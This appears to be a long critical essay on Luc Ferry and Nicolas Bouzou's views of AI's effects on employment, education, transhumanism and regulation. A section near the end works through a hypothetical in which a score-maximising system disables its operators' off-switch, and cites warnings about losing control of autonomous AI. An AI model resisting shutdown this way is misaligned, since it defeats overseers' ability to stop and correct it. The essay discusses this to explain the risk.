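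Better measurements come from Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records. They found no significant effect on pay or hours by 2024, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1 per cent. Chatbots saved their users around 3 per cent of their working time, far too little to double a clerk's output. The study is reassuring only about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, because AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves came later.

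Bouzou has been right so far that AI would not cause mass unemployment. But he paid less attention to how people get their first job, which is where job losses seem to be occurring.

Jobs that survive can also get worse. In *Un taylorisme augmenté* ("An augmented Taylorism"), reviewed in La Vie des idées (2025), the sociologist Juan Sebastián Carbonell argues that AI divides work into ever smaller tasks, as factory managers did a century ago. He wants workers to resist this rather than accept it as fate. Neither unemployment figures nor the rise in living standards that Ferry likes to recall can establish whether AI is making work worse.

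### Advice for children and schools

The subtitle of Ferry and Bouzou's essay mentions preparing children, but the published outline lists no lessons or reforms. Their separate books suggest what they would recommend. Bouzou's "conservative progressivism" of 2016 relied on the family and classical culture, and in 2017 he stressed social and creative work. Ferry has written philosophy for young people. A programme of general culture, character and continued training would be consistent with these books, although the details are inferred.

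Good evidence supports the emphasis on social skills. The economist David Deming found that jobs with a high level of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the American labour force between 1980 and 2012. Some evidence also supports general education. Eric Hanushek and colleagues compared 11 countries and found that people with vocational training find work more easily when young but lose this advantage later in life, probably because their skills go out of date. Both findings predate generative AI.

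The need for lifelong training is better established than its effectiveness. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) think the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, with many of the new jobs in healthcare, as Bouzou expected. But about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and only one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Reviews of public training schemes usually find small effects at first and larger ones after two or three years, which is a long time for workers who need an income.

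Schools also have trouble supplying what a first job used to teach. The Burning Glass Institute's *All Research* includes a study of Colorado that found that demand for good work placements far exceeds supply, and that a system built for college students cannot reach large numbers of secondary school pupils. If employers hire fewer beginners, apprenticeships and placements may matter more than any change to the syllabus. The Burning Glass Institute and aiEDU (2026), an education charity, have used labour market data to work out which school skills AI makes more or less valuable. Bouzou instead starts from what he thinks people need to live well.

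Bouzou's case for classical culture and the family is therefore a conviction, which may be sound but which no employment statistic could confirm. The same is true of his view of work. In the conclusion that Jutzet quotes, he dreams of a world where people do not want to retire and dislike Sunday because it passes too slowly. Other thinkers hope that AI will let people find dignity outside employment. If paid work does become scarce, children who have learned to expect most of life's meaning from a job will be badly prepared.

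### Laurent Alexandre's attack on the universities

Laurent Alexandre, a doctor and essayist, thinks French education is completely unprepared for AI. In a 2026 interview he complained that university leaders plan for the future without mentioning AI, and that nobody tells young people which occupations to prepare for. He and Olivier Babeau wrote *Ne faites plus d'études* ("Stop studying"). Discussing the book with de Pape in *Laurent Alexandre*, he says universities are sending "our children" to the slaughter. He recommends teaching oneself, taking very short courses and learning to direct several AI systems at once. He says that if he were 18, he would start a company immediately.

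Alexandre agrees with Bouzou that people must adapt, but his remedy is almost the opposite. Classical culture takes years to acquire and is supposed to last a lifetime, whereas a short course in this year's AI tools may be out of date next year. Alexandre also expects AI to surpass nearly all humans in 2027, and if it does, skill in directing it may not protect anyone for long.

The present labour market doesn't support the advice to stop studying either. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that about 85 per cent of growing jobs in the United States require a credential or certificate, and in France young people without a diploma are several times more likely to be unemployed than graduates. Degrees may lose value if firms keep hiring fewer beginners, but having none still wouldn't be an advantage. Self-teaching suits people who are already confident and motivated. Alexandre blames universities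 for admitting students he considers not clever or brave enough, but he has little to offer those students.

He is more convincing when he says that schools and universities are unprepared. Teachers can hardly train pupils for particular occupations when economists disagree about which ones will grow. That uncertainty supports a broad education more than a short one.

### Ferry's later view of work

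Ferry's 2025 book on AI has a different tone. The library's summary lists seven questions, including whether there will be companies without employees, which would go well beyond the ordinary turnover of creative destruction. Ferry also says that AI now produces far better texts, images and videos than the most talented humans do. If he is right, artistic creativity no longer belongs on Bouzou's 2017 list of human advantages.

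The meaning of complementarity has also changed. In Jutzet's account of Bouzou's book, it was already emerging as a model, but by 2025 Ferry was asking how to organise it and complaining that no politician had grasped what was at stake. Irwin and Brown report one possible way, proposed by Gene Sperling, an adviser to three American presidents. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services, and put full employment ahead of cash payments to people who lose their work. Bouzou also prefers jobs to a basic income, but as a liberal who wants lower public spending he might object to the cost. A later statement from him on AI and employment is hard to find.

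## Philosophical argument: transhumanism, machine intelligence and regulation

Besides fearing that new technology will take their jobs, people may fear that it will change what human beings are or that machines will escape human control. Employment figures are little help in assessing these last two fears. Ferry addresses them as a philosopher, mostly in *La révolution transhumaniste* (2016) and in later lectures.

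### What holds the third industrial revolution together

In the introduction to the 2016 book, which also appears in the Spanish edition (*La revolución transhumanista*, Alianza Editorial), Ferry groups most of the eight seemingly unrelated innovations on his list under the acronym NBIC: nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, by which he means AI and robotics. He thinks they matter most in combination and will probably change medicine and the economy more in forty years than the previous four thousand years did.

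Ferry singles out two results of this convergence, transhumanism and the "collaborative" economy of Uber and Airbnb. He argues that both depend on the same data and software, and that both give people a choice about things they once had to accept, such as a child's genes or the need to own a car. But a government could ban embryo editing without restricting Airbnb. In *Transumanismo*, a critical review of the book, Vilaça (2022) sees no intrinsic connection between the platforms and transhumanism.

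The published outline of *Sagesse et folie* keeps the phrase "third industrial revolution" but mentions only AI and robotics, not transhumanism or conscious machines. A lecture Ferry gave in São Paulo in 2019, which Thomé summarises in *Sentidos da vida*, is a better guide to his thinking that year. By then he saw AI as the driving force of the revolution. He said that there would be no collaborative economy or biotechnology without it, and presented transhumanism as its third consequence, after collaborative platforms and driverless cars. The claim about biotechnology is too strong, since biologists were already engineering genes in the 1970s. The essay may well repeat some of the 2016 arguments, but the ones that follow come from Ferry's work, and Bouzou may not share them.

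### Improving humans or replacing them

Ferry divides the transhumanists into two camps. One wants to improve human beings while keeping them human. He considers this camp an heir to the humanism of Pico della Mirandola and Condorcet, who believed that people could perfect themselves without limit. The other, which he associates with the American engineer Ray Kurzweil, wants to create a new species, perhaps a far more intelligent hybrid of human and machine. Ferry regards this second project, posthumanism, as a break with every kind of humanism.

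*De l'humain au posthumain* questions the distinction between transhumanism and posthumanism. It describes transhumanism as a transition towards the posthuman, because its supporters want to free people from biology altogether. The philosopher André Comte-Sponville, a friend of Ferry's, keeps the distinction but rejects both projects. In a foreword for the Institut Diderot (2023), he defends a "humanism of finitude", which accepts human limits.

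The difficulty for Ferry is that many small enhancements can add up to a large change. An implant that restores sight leaves its owner as human as before, and so might one that improves memory a little, but it is hard to say the same of the hundredth implant. To decide where to stop, Ferry needs an account of what makes someone human. He takes his from Rousseau: humans, unlike animals, are free to become something other than what nature made them. O Popular's *IA é guiada por valores humanos, diz Luc Ferry* (2025) reports that he repeated this view in a speech in Brazil in November 2025. But by this test, a heavily modified person who could still make free choices would be fully human, so it permits much more than Ferry seems to want.

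### Living to 130

In 2016, Ferry admitted that research on slowing ageing had made progress only in fungi and fruit flies. But he thought biology had advanced so fast since the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953 that nobody could rule out much longer lives. By 2019 he was bolder, telling his São Paulo audience that living to 130 was "for tomorrow" and that his daughters might reach that age in good health.

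The longest documented life is that of Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. After 110, roughly half of the survivors die each year. At that rate, the chance that someone aged 110 will reach 130 is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. Better conventional care will therefore not get Ferry's daughters to 130; they would need a treatment that slows ageing itself. *Transhumanisme*, in the French research agency's magazine CNRS Le Journal, dismisses as fantasy the promise of living for 300 years that L'Express drew from Ferry's book. Ferry's move from "not impossible" to "tomorrow" is the kind of overstatement that Droit complained about.

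He is more careful about whether a very long life would be desirable. He asks whether people who could die only by accident, murder or suicide would still want to work, learn or have children, and points out that a book or a piece of music without an end has no meaning. He tends to think that those who love life would find a way to make such a long one worthwhile.

### The argument for regulation

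Ferry begins the 2016 book with a Chinese team that tried to edit the genomes of human embryos in April 2015. His argument has four steps.

1. The power to alter human beings exists or soon will.
2. A total ban would not last. If doctors could remove Alzheimer's disease, cystic fibrosis or Huntington's disease from an embryo, parents would want them to, even if the change were irreversible. Religious opposition would fail, as it failed to stop assisted reproduction.
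3. A free market would be intolerable, because it would allow whatever science made possible, including hybrids of human, machine and animal, and because unequal access to the new medicine would divide society.
4. Governments must therefore decide what to allow and what to forbid, if possible by international agreement.

The second step is a forecast of what people will demand, and it does not show that they would be right. Ferry supports it with the figure that 97 per cent of pregnant women who learn that they may have a child with Down's syndrome choose abortion, but this also shows only what people choose. He also overstates the harm a ban would do. Most couples at risk of passing on Huntington's disease or cystic fibrosis can already have embryos tested and choose a healthy one, without any gene editing. So far, bans have also held. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the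 first gene-edited babies in 2018, a court sent him to prison, and most countries with rules on the subject still forbid the practice.

In the third step, Ferry appeals to the "reflex of terror" that hybrids provoke in almost everyone. This is close to the heuristic of fear proposed by Jonas, whom Ferry had attacked. Inequality is the better reason, because it would matter even if nobody found the results frightening.

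Ferry is clear about the extremes. He would allow repairing defective genes in embryos, which he thinks nobody can reasonably oppose, and forbid creating a new species. He would also allow a German microchip for people with retinitis pigmentosa, a hereditary disease that is slowly blinding some 40,000 people in France. The chip sits behind the retina, turns light into electrical signals and sends them along the optic nerve to the brain. Ferry writes that it restores much of a patient's sight. In practice the gains were modest, and Retina Implant, a German company that made such a chip, closed in 2019, partly because the chip helped patients too little in everyday life.

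The hard cases lie between these extremes. One that worries Ferry, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, is a chip that would give its owner the eyesight of an eagle. Parents might also want to choose a child's height, intelligence or character. Ferry wants "intelligent" limits but does not say what they are. Vilaça agrees with him that regulation has to be global and should be in place before some of the techniques arrive, but notes that Ferry does not propose any and has little hope that states could impose it. Ferry says regulation would be difficult because the technologies change quickly, few politicians understand them, and the companies behind them are enormous.

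### Objections from both sides

The American philosopher Michael Sandel, in *The Case against Perfection* (2007), thinks enhancement would do harm even if it created no monsters. He wants parents to accept children as gifts, not as products of their own design. He also thinks people with rare talents share their rewards partly because they know they were lucky. If families could buy talent, he argues, the successful would feel they owed others nothing, and people would blame parents for failing to prevent a child's disability.

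Ferry answers the idea of the gift by arguing, as he told his São Paulo audience, that nature is not a moral model but "the selection of the old, the disabled and the weak", and that people have every right to correct it. This argument works against anyone who thinks nature is sacred, but less well against Sandel, who approves of curing disease and worries about how people would treat one another. Ferry also fears inequality, so he has reason to accept at least that part of the objection.

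The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's objection is harder to answer in this way because it is about freedom. Grown children can reject the way their parents brought them up, but they cannot undo a genetic design, so the parents remain co-authors of a life that should belong to the child. Habermas makes an exception for serious diseases, where one can presume the child's consent, so Ferry's example of Alzheimer's disease does not count against him. Vilaça considers Ferry's four objections to Habermas pertinent. Parents who choose a child's genes may have very definite plans for the child, whereas genes inherited by chance reflect nobody's plans. This difference weakens an obvious reply, in line with Ferry's general view, that nobody chooses their own genes and that leaving them to chance is no better for the child than leaving them to a parent.

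Defenders of enhancement attack Ferry's position from the other side, and he reports one of their arguments himself. In it, two men are both 1.45 metres tall, one because of a childhood illness and the other because his parents are short. Since they suffer equally, they argue, a doctor has no reason to treat only the first. Ferry concedes that the line between curing and improving is blurred, and asks instead whether a change makes people more human or less. That question doesn't help to decide whether a doctor should have given the second man growth hormone when he was a child. American regulators did not need it in 2003, when they approved the hormone for healthy children whose height fell below a set threshold, whatever the cause. Such a rule is arbitrary for children close to the threshold, but doctors can apply it.

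Another complaint is that Ferry argues with a caricature of transhumanism. In a lecture available from the Église protestante unie d'Auteuil (2023), the French transhumanist Marc Roux says that French critics focused on the movement's radical early years, although it had begun to grow more moderate and progressive by the late 1990s. Vilaça adds that transhumanists do not favour every enhancement and that some, such as Allen Buchanan and James Hughes, reject a free market in enhancement. The complaint is only partly fair, because Ferry's portrait of the movement includes equality, prudence and democratic debate. But the positions Roux and Vilaça describe do mean that many transhumanists could accept his conclusion.

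### Can a machine think?

In São Paulo, Ferry distinguished two kinds of weak AI. Narrow weak AI learns one task, such as playing chess or spotting a tumour. Broad weak AI can learn much more and might diagnose illnesses better than doctors. Ferry said he did not believe in strong AI, which would also have emotions such as anger, love and jealousy, and would run on silicon instead of living cells.

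Not everyone uses "strong AI" this way. In a review of a book by the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois, La Vie des idées (2018) describes strong AI as intelligence superior to human thought. The claim that strong AI is nearly here and the claim that it will never exist may therefore be about different things.

One of Ferry's two main reasons for doubt is that a machine can imitate an emotion perfectly and still feel nothing. This is a good reason not to trust appearances, but it cannot show that no machine will ever feel. If consciousness depends only on how the parts of a brain work together, an exact copy in silicon should be conscious too. To deny this, Ferry would have to explain what the copy lacked. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues assessed AI systems against the leading scientific theories of consciousness. They found no strong candidate for a conscious machine,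 but no obvious technical obstacle to building one.

His other reason concerns freedom. He says in O Popular's *IA não será capaz de superar os humanos no âmbito dos valores* that even a superintelligent AI could not surpass humans in moral, aesthetic, political or spiritual values. It may have opinions about values, but only because humans "aligned" it with a moral outlook it did not choose. Children do not choose their first moral outlook either, though they can revise it later. Ferry also assumes that developers decide what the machine will value, but they write very little of a modern system's behaviour by hand. They train it on vast amounts of text and reward the answers they like, and the result can differ from what they intended.

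### Danger without awareness

Machines could still be harmful even if Ferry is right that they will never be conscious. A system can do damage if it has a goal, can plan, and its measure of success leaves out something people care about. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no desires but could still block his escapes.

Suppose a system scores 100 points for finishing a task. There is a 10 per cent chance that its operators will switch it off halfway, and disabling the switch would lower its score by 2 points. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If it disables the switch, it scores 100 − 2 = 98. A program that picks the higher number will disable the switch, even if it has no hatred, fear of death or sense of self. Its designers can add a penalty for touching the switch, but they would have to foresee every other harmful shortcut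 too.

In the 2019 lecture, Ferry came close to inferring that AI is not dangerous because it is not conscious. The outline of *Sagesse et folie* does not contain this inference, so it should not be attributed to the book. Ferry attached the danger to strong AI, in which he does not believe. He recalled the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that creating such beings might be humanity's last great step, and took it to mean that they would want to eliminate us, as rivals do in Darwin's world. But Hawking's fear did not depend on machines having feelings. In 2015 Hawking wrote that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". Ferry ended the lecture by saying that his only worry was that the United States and China were the only countries in the race.

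### Ferry's proposals and the AI of 2026

In his January 2025 book on whether AI will replace or complement humans, Ferry took the prospect of very capable machines more seriously. According to the library's summary, most AI researchers are convinced that an AI will surpass humans in every domain within a decade. That was an exaggeration at the time, since the combined forecast in a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers was a 50% chance of such a machine by 2047. Many forecasts have become much shorter since. Ferry also asks whether machines could be conscious, whether they might lead to immortality, and how to regulate them.

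Ferry gave part of his answer to the last question in Brazil that November. The measures he considered most urgent were labels on content made with AI, an end to anonymous accounts on social networks, and shared legal liability for platforms over what they spread. Labels would help against deepfakes, and the European Union's AI Act already requires some. It is more doubtful that ending anonymity would help. South Korea made large websites check their users' identities from 2007, but its Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012 after finding no clear fall in illegal posts. All three measures target people who misuse AI or spread its products, so none would restrain a system that caused harm by itself.

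This omission has become more serious. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In March 2025 METR put this length at about one hour for the best model and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. It has risen steeply since. The tasks are largely software tasks with answers that METR can check, so the figure is a weaker guide to work where success is a matter of judgement. Even so, a system that works alone for many hours has far more opportunity to take a harmful shortcut than one that answers a single question, and it could still be weak AI in Ferry's terms.

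In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They thought that, among other risks, humans could lose control of autonomous AI systems and that this could lead to human extinction. They hoped that scientists, policymakers and the public could help reduce these risks, but warned that companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. They therefore asked the companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. The signatories were a tiny share of the two companies' staff, but they knew the work first-hand. Their warning also bears directly on Ferry's argument about values, in which he assumes that humans have succeeded in aligning the machine.

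Ferry has known for years that competition between countries is an obstacle to regulation. He describes a 2002 American report that recommended heavy investment in human enhancement, partly for fear that less scrupulous countries would get there first. Stubbs (2026), in *Y a-t-il un pilote dans l’IA?*, finds the same reasoning in the United States today: prominent figures in Silicon Valley have resigned in alarm at how autonomous AI is becoming, but slowing down would mean leaving first place to China. Ferry wants Europe both to join this race and to set firm limits on it. Each aim is reasonable, but a European government trying to catch up with two much larger rivals would find it hard to be stricter than they are.
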